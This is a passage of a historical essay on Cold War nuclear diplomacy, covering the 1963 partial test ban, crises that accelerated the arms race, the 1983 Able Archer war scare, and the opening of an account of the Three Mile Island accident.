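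Leaving out underground tests solved the problem, because each government could check the remaining ban from its own territory and from aircraft and ships, without the other's permission. Eisenhower had already proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in September 1961. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis began, American and British diplomats presented a full draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Khrushchev rejected each proposal and kept insisting that underground tests must stop too.

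### From Cuba to Moscow

Khrushchev and Kennedy took up a test ban as they ended the Cuban missile crisis. In his message of 28 October 1962, Khrushchev said he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and general disarmament (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). Kennedy replied that day that the two might make real progress "as we step back from danger", and gave priority to a test ban (letter reproduced by UMBC). On 19 December Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle. Kennedy answered that he was encouraged, and called inspections essential to a reliable agreement.

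The talks failed again in January 1963, when three-power meetings in New York broke down over the number of inspections. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". Discussions continued through secret letters and private visitors, including Norman Cousins, an American editor who met Khrushchev several times to look for a way around the dispute. In April the Americans and British proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev later agreed.

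On 10 June Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for easing the Cold War and promised that the United States would conduct no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries conducted none. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev dropped his demand for a complete ban and endorsed a limited ban, which he had refused for years.

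The envoys, Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain, met Khrushchev on 15 July and first asked for a complete ban. He withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections, and compared Western promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. The Americans had suspected that he would not negotiate over underground tests, because nobody had answered when they telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew in Moscow, and the Soviets would have needed those experts for such talks.

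The limited treaty took ten days to negotiate. One of the harder points was how a country could withdraw. Harriman wanted the text to mention nuclear explosions by other states, so that senators could see the United States would not be trapped if China began testing. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused to include wording that pointed so plainly to China. They settled on a right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject jeopardised a country's supreme interests. The negotiators also dropped an exception for peaceful explosions, which the Atomic Energy Commission wanted for projects such as a second Panama Canal. The final text also banned underground explosions if their debris crossed a border. The three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

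Kennedy still needed two thirds of the Senate. He told aides that approval would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to the thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*. The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it, but they supported it on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy accepted these conditions. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed, and it took effect on 10 October.

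### Cuba, China and Germany

Responsible Statecraft's *What ever happened to our fear of Armageddon?* (2022) claims that the crisis directly produced the treaty, "in combination with other factors". That is a safe claim, but it gives little idea of how much the other factors mattered.

The best evidence that the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the treaty is what the leaders themselves said. Kennedy and Khrushchev both raised disarmament on the day they settled the crisis, before either could have known how history would remember it. In their New Year message, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev and Brezhnev recalled the year's near-disaster and called for energetic work on problems that might cause new crises. Allison reads the central passage of Kennedy's American University speech as a lesson from Cuba, that nuclear powers must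 not leave a rival to choose between humiliation and war. The timing also fits, since Khrushchev refused the limited treaty in August 1962 and accepted essentially the same bargain eleven months later, and the crisis was the largest event in between.

But fear of war does not seem to have been enough, because the January talks failed while that fear was fresh, even though the two sides were only two inspections apart, counting Kennedy's private limit. Khrushchev's one concession after Cuba was on inspections, and he withdrew it. In July 1963 he made the move that made a treaty possible, when he had another reason to do so.

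That reason was China, whose communist party was quarrelling openly with the Soviet one. Chinese envoys led by Deng Xiaoping were in Moscow for bitter talks at almost the same time as Harriman. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to give up nuclear tests that poisoned the air. At a reception on 24 July, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help call Beijing to account when it tested its first bomb. Kennedy also wanted to restrain China, and told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond to these hints, and suggested that having the bomb would make China more restrained. He may have wanted to embarrass Beijing without helping Washington to disarm it.

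Another explanation is that the Soviets feared West Germany would get nuclear weapons, either alone or through the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that European allies would help to run. Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace*, argues that the German nuclear question lay at the heart of the Cold War, and that a fairly stable peace came only when governments had resolved it. West Germany was expected to sign the test ban treaty, which would make a German bomb harder to develop. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was bitter that Washington had not consulted him, but he complained that the treaty might amount to recognising East Germany, not that it would hinder a German bomb. Time's *Cold War* reported the same fear of recognition in Bonn during the talks. Soviet concern about West Germany explains well why Moscow had an interest in a test ban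 throughout the period, but it does less to explain why Khrushchev changed his mind in July 1963.

American motives had also formed before the crisis. In about July 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised Kennedy that a complete ban would probably favour the United States because it was ahead, and that an atmospheric ban would let it keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his journal that on 9 July 1963 Kennedy cut off an objection from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs by saying the ban was "to the advantage of the U.S." A CIA briefing three weeks later listed possible Soviet motives, including isolating China, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and calming Europe enough to cut defence spending. Burr and Montford's summary of the briefing does not include fear of another crisis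 like Cuba. But the CIA was guessing, and officials explaining a rival's behaviour tend to look for calculation instead of fear.

The treaty's content is another reason to doubt that the Cuban missile crisis was the main cause. A treaty written in response to the crisis might have restricted where states could place missiles, or how their navies could hunt submarines. This one banned the kind of explosion that had contaminated the Lucky Dragon. Bravo and the campaign against fallout had made atmospheric testing unpopular around the world, and so determined which limit was easiest to agree on. The missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to keep trying after the talks had failed, and China probably gave Khrushchev a reason to settle when he did. Without the crisis, a partial ban would still have been likely sometime in the 1960s, though perhaps not while both leaders were in power,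 a period that ended with Kennedy's death in November 1963.

### Tests before and after the treaty

The treaty led to a large and lasting fall in atmospheric testing. From 1953 to 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain averaged 38 atmospheric tests a year. After 1963 they held none. France and China refused to sign. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, the last in 1974, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. Together they held 73 tests in 17 years, or about four a year, roughly a ninth of the earlier rate. The number of tests is only a rough guide to fallout, because one large explosion near the ground, such as Bravo, can do more damage than many small ones high up. Still, Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health, and nothing in the record contradicts them.

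The treaty has also lasted far longer than the moratorium. Its original parties observed it through the Vietnam War and the rest of the Cold War, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 125 parties today. One likely reason the treaty lasted longer is that other countries could detect violations, whereas the moratorium had covered underground tests, which each side suspected the other of holding in secret. The treaty also let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground, so they had less reason to press for withdrawal.

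The treaty did little to slow the arms race because it allowed underground testing, which increased after 1963, according to EBSCO's summary, and continued for three decades. The State Department concedes that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons", in a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes. McNamara had even argued to Adenauer in the treaty's favour that it would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain. The treaty probably did restrict the development of very large bombs, which are the hardest to test underground and in which the Joint Chiefs believed Moscow was ahead.

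Meeting the Joint Chiefs' conditions for supporting the treaty cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Until 1993, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors maintained ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff in Nevada and Hawaii and on Johnston Island, ready for atmospheric tests that the United States never held. The programme cost little compared with the arms race and helped secure domestic support for the treaty, but it did so by keeping the United States able to resume the tests it had agreed to give up.

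Kennedy had also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared that an American president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear states, and Allison counts nine today. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, gives the treaty some of the credit because underground tests cost much more. The test ban's effect is hard to separate from that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) says the test ban helped prepare the way for the 1968 treaty. The test ban did not restrain the countries that most worried Kennedy. China exploded its first bomb a year after the ban took effect. Kennedy hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that American help could make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle refused help with conditions.

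### The delay of a full ban

The parties promised in the treaty to seek an end to all nuclear tests "for all time" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), but they took 33 years to complete a treaty that would do so. Kimball and Boese think the limited ban was partly responsible for the delay, because it removed the most visible and hated part of the arms race and so weakened public pressure for a full ban. Few of the people who had marched against radioactive milk were likely to march against tests under the Nevada desert.

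The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* argues that a total ban, adopted while the nuclear powers were still learning, could have prevented some of the most dangerous weapons of the Cold War, including the hydrogen bomb and warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. To prevent the hydrogen bomb, a ban would have had to come by the early 1950s, since both superpowers had exploded hydrogen devices by August 1953. The argument is stronger for small warheads, because the underground tests the treaty allowed were well suited to developing them.

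A full test ban was not possible in 1963, so the limited treaty did not displace one then. Khrushchev would no longer accept inspections, and the Joint Chiefs and much of the Senate opposed a full ban even with them. The alternative that summer was more atmospheric testing. The argument that the limited treaty delayed a full ban is more convincing for the later 1960s and 1970s, when public pressure might have counted for more if people could still have seen mushroom clouds. But that pressure might not have lasted, since the July 1961 poll found that Americans supported testing by a wide margin when they thought the Soviets might be getting ahead.

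The limited treaty provided one route to a full ban, because a third of its parties can call a conference to amend it. In 1988 six countries, led by Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending it to underground tests, and the conference met in January 1991. Any amendment required the consent of all three original parties, and the United States made clear that it would block the proposal.

States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Verification, the original obstacle, had become easier by then. Seismologists could detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, and Moscow had long accepted foreign inspectors on its territory under other treaties. The US Senate rejected the treaty anyway, by 51 votes to 48. Opponents still argued that nobody could verify it. Some of them surely believed this, but the military and the laboratories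 had wanted to keep testing since 1954, when they objected to a moratorium for quite different reasons.

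## Crises that sped up the arms race, and the war scare of 1983

Some shocks of the early Cold War led the superpowers to build more weapons, and faster. Anyone who studies only the hotline and the test ban will therefore overestimate how often fear leads governments to accept limits. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union signed both agreements within a year, but then spent a decade enlarging its missile force.

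### The first Soviet bomb and the American hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Debate in Washington turned to a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the idea since the war, but few others supported it before the Soviet test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission described the question as whether to develop a bomb that could obliterate 100 or more square miles.

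The Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against it, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the bomb's practical effect "almost one of genocide", in a passage the Nuclear Museum quotes. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and they suggested asking other countries to pledge not to build one, so a proposal for restraint was available when the shock came.

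There was also a proposal to escalate, and it had more powerful supporters. Teller, the military and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, all pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but it is doubtful that he ever seriously considered refusing. In January 1950 he asked his advisers whether the Soviets could make such a bomb. They thought so, and on 31 January he announced that American work on the bomb would go ahead. According to *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by William Foster, the acting defence secretary, Truman also ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb to begin at the same time.

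HISTORY.com's *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) names a second shock, the discovery that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb programme, had spied for Moscow. But British police arrested Fuchs two days after Truman's announcement, so his exposure probably did more to speed up the programme than to start it. The Soviet test is a much more likely cause, since the hydrogen bomb had little support before the test, the decision came five months after it, and Truman's own question was about the Soviets. The growth of the American stockpile, from about 170 warheads in 1949 to more than 18,000 in 1960, is harder to attribute, because the Korean War began in June 1950 and made more money available for almost every kind of weapon.

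### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik hurt nobody, but it was a warning shot in the broad sense because its rocket was a version of the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could in principle carry a hydrogen bomb to an American city.

The next month a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, urged Eisenhower to build missiles much faster and to spend heavily on fallout shelters. Eisenhower, who had seen U-2 photographs that the public had not, rejected much of the advice. He could not dispel the belief that the United States had fallen behind, and Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The true number was about four, and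 the United States was well ahead.

The escalation continued after the mistake was corrected. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters as early as February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. Kennedy still increased missile production, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Some build-up would have happened without Sputnik, because the Air Force had been developing its first ICBM as a top priority since 1955. Sputnik sped up the work and made it politically hard to oppose.

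Sputnik also encouraged restraint, though this effect was smaller. Eisenhower responded to the launch by bringing a committee of scientists into the White House. Their advice gave him an alternative to the bomb laboratories' advice when he offered to stop nuclear testing in 1958.

### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev gave Kennedy six months to settle the status of West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied although it lay inside East Germany. Kennedy responded in July by asking Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the presidential adviser Paul Nitze, names Berlin and Cuba as crises in which the United States and the Soviet Union came very close to nuclear war.

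On 1 September the Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July, before the wall went up. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note warning that new tests would mostly help the Americans, and that Khrushchev rebuked him for meddling in politics. Khrushchev seems to have wanted the tests largely as a show of strength. But Soviet laboratories also had designs waiting to be tested, so Moscow would probably have broken the moratorium eventually, and the Berlin crisis mostly explains why it did so that September.

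In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He meant to discourage Khrushchev from pushing further over Berlin, but he also made public that the missile gap favored the United States. About seven months later Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary on why machines should not make launch decisions, describes the deployment as an attempt to improve the nuclear balance. That motive is compatible with the wish to deter an invasion of Cuba, and it makes the 1962 crisis partly a result of the 1961 escalation.

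### The Soviet build-up after Cuba

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former intelligence official, says in NTI's *Ask the Experts* that the fright of 1962 left both sides determined to constrain the arms race. As evidence he cites the agreements of the following decade, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the start of strategic arms talks in 1969 and the Moscow summit of 1972. The two countries showed much less restraint in the weapons they built during that decade.

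| | 1962 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear warheads | 25,500 | 26,500 |
| Soviet nuclear warheads | 3,300 | 14,500 |
| American ICBMs | 200 | 1,054 |
| Soviet ICBMs | 40 | 1,500 |

The American warhead figures come from the government's declassified count. The Soviet figures are outside estimates, and those for Soviet ICBMs in 1962 range from about 20 to 75. Despite this uncertainty, the American lead in warheads clearly fell, from nearly eight to one to less than two to one, and the Soviet ICBM force became larger than the American one around 1970. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank as the military retired older weapons.

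The best-known evidence that the Cuban missile crisis caused the Soviet build-up is a single remark by Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. While arranging the withdrawal of Soviet bombers from Cuba, he told the American negotiator John McCloy that Moscow would keep the agreement but would never let itself be caught in such a position again. American accounts differ over his exact words. Kuznetsov also had no authority over missile production, and he had a reason to sound defiant at the end of a humiliating negotiation.

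The timing gives mixed support to the idea that the Cuban missile crisis drove the Soviet missile buildup. Moscow approved the heavy R-36 missile in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and the lighter UR-100, which became the most numerous Soviet ICBM, in March 1963, five months after it. The Soviet warhead stockpile grew at nearly the same estimated pace before and after, by about 850 a year in 1961 and 1962 and about 950 a year over the next four years. Those estimates are too rough to settle the question, and a decision made in 1963 might not have affected the stockpile until 1966 or later. The Soviet Union had about 40 ICBMs while the United States was planning for around a thousand, so Moscow would have built many more even without the crisis. The crisis probably made the programme larger and more urgent, and helped the Soviet military win arguments over money, especially after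 Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

The build-up also complicates Mowatt-Larssen's list of agreements. The superpowers began formal talks on limiting their missiles only when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. Their 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers at roughly what each side had built or begun building, and left both free to put several warheads on one missile. Moscow would hardly have accepted a freeze in 1963, when the Americans were so far ahead. Some of the later restraint may therefore have depended on the build-up.

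### The autumn of 1983

US-Soviet relations were bad again by 1983. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO, the American-led alliance, was about to receive Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet targets from West Germany within minutes.

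On 26 September, Soviet early-warning satellites signaled an American missile attack. According to Brookings, the sensors had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be far bigger and did not recommend retaliation.

In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Many accounts date the exercise to 2–11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an Air Force report that contradicts those dates. The nuclear phase came near the end. According to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive, the 1983 exercise used substantially changed procedures and message formats, and it simulated forces moving from normal readiness through every stage of alert.

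Some Soviet forces responded with a real alert. American signals intelligence reported that the alert in one formation, the 4th Air Army, included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, advised against raising American readiness in response. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he wrote that a precautionary American alert could have led to a disaster. His memorandum prompted the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret records, to investigate. After more than 75 interviews, the board concluded in 1990 that Washington might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", the National Security Archive reports. The board had little doubt that the Soviets had been genuinely worried, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or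 answer a NATO strike.

Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He went through records from across the former Soviet bloc and found no sign that its leaders thought the exercise was cover for an attack. East German planners knew the scenario in advance, and their best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to his attention. The Soviet bloc ended its alert on 9 November, the day the scenario moved to nuclear weapons, although a frightened command would have stayed ready then.

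Miles also disputes two supporting stories. He shows that RYaN, a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was still a research project, and that its designers did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. Many accounts treat it as if it were already giving warnings. He sees the satellite alarm as evidence of calm, because Petrov dismissed it at once and the General Staff immediately agreed with him. Miles traces most claims of a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who was spying for Britain. Later writers repeated Gordievsky's story by citing one another.

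His evidence is stronger on the Politburo than on the air bases. Leaders who thought an attack might be coming would very likely have left some trace in so many archives. But several of his witnesses were retired Soviet officers, who had reason to deny ever having panicked. In an early 1984 analysis cited by the National Security Archive, the Soviet General Staff said that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Even two senior CIA officials, replying to Perroots, agreed that Soviet air forces in central Europe had been on "an abnormally high alert".

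Perroots's worry could be justified even if the Politburo was not frightened. A nervous Soviet air command and a cautious American one could have kept raising their readiness in response to each other without orders from the top, as the submarine and depth-charge crews of 1962 had nearly done. So there was probably some danger, though much less than in October 1962. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington in both years, thought only the Cuban crisis had truly threatened a clash. Historians may not learn much more from American records soon. In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on the exercise, including Perroots's memorandum, from a volume of its official history.

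### Reagan's change of tone and the 1987 treaty

On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The National Security Archive quotes a passage in which he later wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to meet their leaders face to face. In January 1984 he gave a warmer speech on relations with Moscow.

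His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered it differently. In a 1988 memorandum he said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways Washington should not worry about, or pretending to be afraid in order to influence it. The diary deserves more weight, since Reagan wrote it at the time and for himself. But that passage does not mention Able Archer, and other things were on his mind. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* notes that at about the same time he received his first briefing on the nuclear war plans, which estimated that a "winnable" war would kill 60 million people or more. In October, before the exercise, he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and found it deeply depressing. He had wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons even before that, and had called for them in the "evil empire" speech.

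Four years passed between the war scare and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Soviets walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs arrived, and Gorbachev came to power only in March 1985. He and Reagan nearly agreed at Reykjavik in 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons within ten years. In December 1987 they signed the treaty, which McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, calls the first agreement to dismantle an entire class of nuclear weapons. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check the work. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian missile that it said broke the terms.

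The war scare can explain at most the American half of this. If Gorbachev had never heard of Able Archer, it cannot have frightened him into a treaty. An essay in E-International Relations instead credits the European peace movements and the change of Soviet leadership with ending the dispute over the missiles. The change of leadership seems much more important, because the peace movements failed to stop the deployments in 1983, when they were strongest. Reagan's new readiness to talk helped once a Soviet leader was willing to bargain, and the scare may have contributed to that readiness.

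### Learning from experience

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, offers one explanation of why some episodes led to restraint. Governments can change their beliefs through experience, and some of the new beliefs become regimes, or rules and expectations that rivals share in a particular area. He looks for such learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the kinds of forces that deter an attack. Governments learned more in some areas than in others, and regimes can in turn affect what governments learn.

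The Cuban missile crisis fits this account well. Washington and Moscow learned much about losing control of events, and the hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement followed. But Moscow apparently learned that having weaker forces was dangerous, so it built more missiles. Nye can explain how one crisis led to both restraint and escalation because he separates learning about control from learning about the size of forces.

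But the word "learning" suggests improvement, even though governments often learned how to arm themselves better. The US Air Force, for example, became more willing to base missiles on trains after watching the Soviets do it. People can also draw opposite lessons from the same danger. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, called it a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could still serve political ends, while a lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that giving up on victory would sap morale. Nye's categories help describe what each government concluded after a shock, but they can't be used to predict what it will conclude.

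### Leaders who feared nuclear war

Cohen's *When Proliferation Causes Peace* makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He argues that new nuclear weapons embolden leaders at first, because they come to believe they can safely threaten or attack a rival. NIICE's review of the book attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A leader who then comes to fear imminent nuclear war has a vivid example of the danger and becomes cautious. A summary of the book adds that this change requires the leader to regain control of the crisis.

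Khrushchev is the main Cold War case. He threatened the West over Berlin in 1958 and 1961, then sent missiles to Cuba, but he made no more threats on that scale after October 1962. His caution over Berlin is good evidence for Cohen's theory. The Soviet missile force grew during the same period, but that is not evidence against the theory, which explains how leaders behave towards rivals, not how many weapons they build. A leader can avoid confrontations and still order more missiles, perhaps to be safer in the next confrontation.

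But other pressures also pushed Khrushchev toward caution. *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis (Weil, 2011), compares theories of learning with three alternatives: the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and Soviet domestic politics. After Cuba, Khrushchev was still weaker than the Americans, more isolated within the communist world and less secure at home. Any of these might have made him cautious even if the crisis had not frightened him.

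Cohen finds a parallel in Pakistan. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces under General Pervez Musharraf seized positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near Kargil. Musharraf took power in a coup that October. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other at the border for ten months. Cohen suggests that Musharraf "may have" adopted a more moderate policy because he had feared imminent nuclear war, as Khrushchev had forty years earlier. The timing fits, since a ceasefire in Kashmir followed in 2003 and peace talks in 2004. But the United States was also pressing Musharraf to restrain militant groups, and in December 2003 militants twice tried to kill him, which gave him a more personal reason to turn against them.

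The restraint did not outlast Musharraf's presidency. He resigned in August 2008, and that November gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists further militarised crises between India and Pakistan in 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. This is roughly what Cohen's theory should predict, because the fear was Musharraf's alone. If Cohen is right, fear produces lasting restraint only when leaders turn it into arrangements their successors inherit, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did with the hotline.

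The theory explains the other shocks less well. The first Soviet bomb and Sputnik gave nobody reason to expect war that week, so the lack of caution after them proves little. Berlin is harder to explain. If it really brought the superpowers very close to nuclear war, Khrushchev should have become cautious in late 1961, but within a year he had sent missiles to Cuba. Cohen could reply that Khrushchev never personally feared war over Berlin. That may be true, but it needs evidence from 1961, because inferring it from his later boldness assumes the theory is correct. Reagan fits the theory loosely at best. He seems to have been troubled by what he learned afterwards about Soviet fears, and there is no sign that he expected war during the exercise.

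### Shared danger and falling behind

A rival explanation, which puts less weight on leaders' minds, is that a shock brings restraint when both sides feel endangered by the same thing and escalation when one side feels it is behind. This fits the shocks of 1949 and 1957, when Americans feared losing their lead and built more weapons. It also fits the Cuban crisis, where both conditions held. Both governments feared a war neither wanted, so they agreed on a hotline, but the Soviet Union was also far behind, so it built more missiles. The missile gap shows that believing it is behind is enough to make a side escalate, even when the belief is false.

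McDonnell reaches a similar conclusion from three American attempts to cooperate with Moscow. He finds that cooperation lasts when neither side expects to gain or lose ground against the other, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The attempt that succeeded, from 1964 to 1966, produced an understanding over nuclear weapons in NATO that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It denied West Germany its own bomb and did not change the balance between the superpowers. President Johnson had wanted such a treaty since taking office, and no new confrontation forced him into it, so restraint can also come without a new crisis.

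The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons from 1945 until about 1970, but it still signed the test ban in 1963, so being behind was not enough to prevent restraint. How a particular agreement would affect the gap seems to have mattered more. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Moscow rejected the idea within two weeks. The United States was already an open country, so the Soviets would have learned little from the flights, while the Americans would have found targets and discovered how few bombers the Soviets had. The test ban restricted both sides, exposed no secrets and allowed the Soviets to keep developing weapons through underground tests, so they could sign it and go on catching up. By 1987 the gap had closed, and Gorbachev agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846 American ones.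 A government still afraid of falling behind would probably have refused that trade.

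## Three Mile Island and the halt in American reactor building

American utilities were ordering far fewer nuclear reactors even before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They ordered 42 in 1973 alone, but only 13 in the four years before the accident. After 1979, they ordered none for almost thirty years. Many people blame the accident for this halt, but it may have had less effect than they think, because the industry was already in serious trouble.

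### A stuck valve

The plant stands on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. Its Unit 2 reactor had been in commercial service for three months at the time of the accident. In reactors of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine.

Around 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that supplied this second circuit stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a core keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive by-products go on decaying. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. The control-room light for the valve went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light going out meant only that the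 valve had received a signal to close.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses American reactors. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no gauge for the water level around the core because the reactor vessel was supposed to be full at all times. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. As pressure fell, steam formed in the circuit and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its gauge read high while the core was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps when the pumps began to shake.

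The core overheated. More than two hours after the valve stuck, someone closed a backup valve behind it and stopped the leak. About half the core had melted by then, which engineers confirmed only when they examined the inside of the vessel years later. The steel vessel held, and the concrete building around it kept in most of the radioactivity.

Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made nearly the same mistake with the same kind of valve in September 1977. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned his colleagues that operators might shut off the cooling water again, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

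The NRC estimates that about two million people received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Nobody at the edge of the site could have received more than 100 millirem, roughly the area's natural background dose for a year. If risk is proportional to dose, as is usually assumed, the two million people's combined dose of about 2,000 rem would cause about one extra cancer death.

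A few scientists dispute the dose estimates. Wing and colleagues (1997) reanalysed data from a Columbia University study and found more lung cancer and leukaemia where they thought the plume had gone. But most investigations found no detectable effect on health. In 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims of 2,000 plaintiffs because they had not shown that their radiation doses were high enough to possibly cause harm, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

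### Contradictory statements and a film

The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, at first played down the accident. A company spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown" when the core had partly melted. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor repeated the company's assurances that morning but told reporters later in the day that the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe.

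On Friday 30 March, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant. NRC officials near Washington mistook this for a ground-level reading away from the plant and recommended an evacuation. They soon withdrew the recommendation, but Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, many more than he had advised to go. Over the weekend, NRC staff worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. They then worked out that it could not, because the vessel did not contain enough oxygen.

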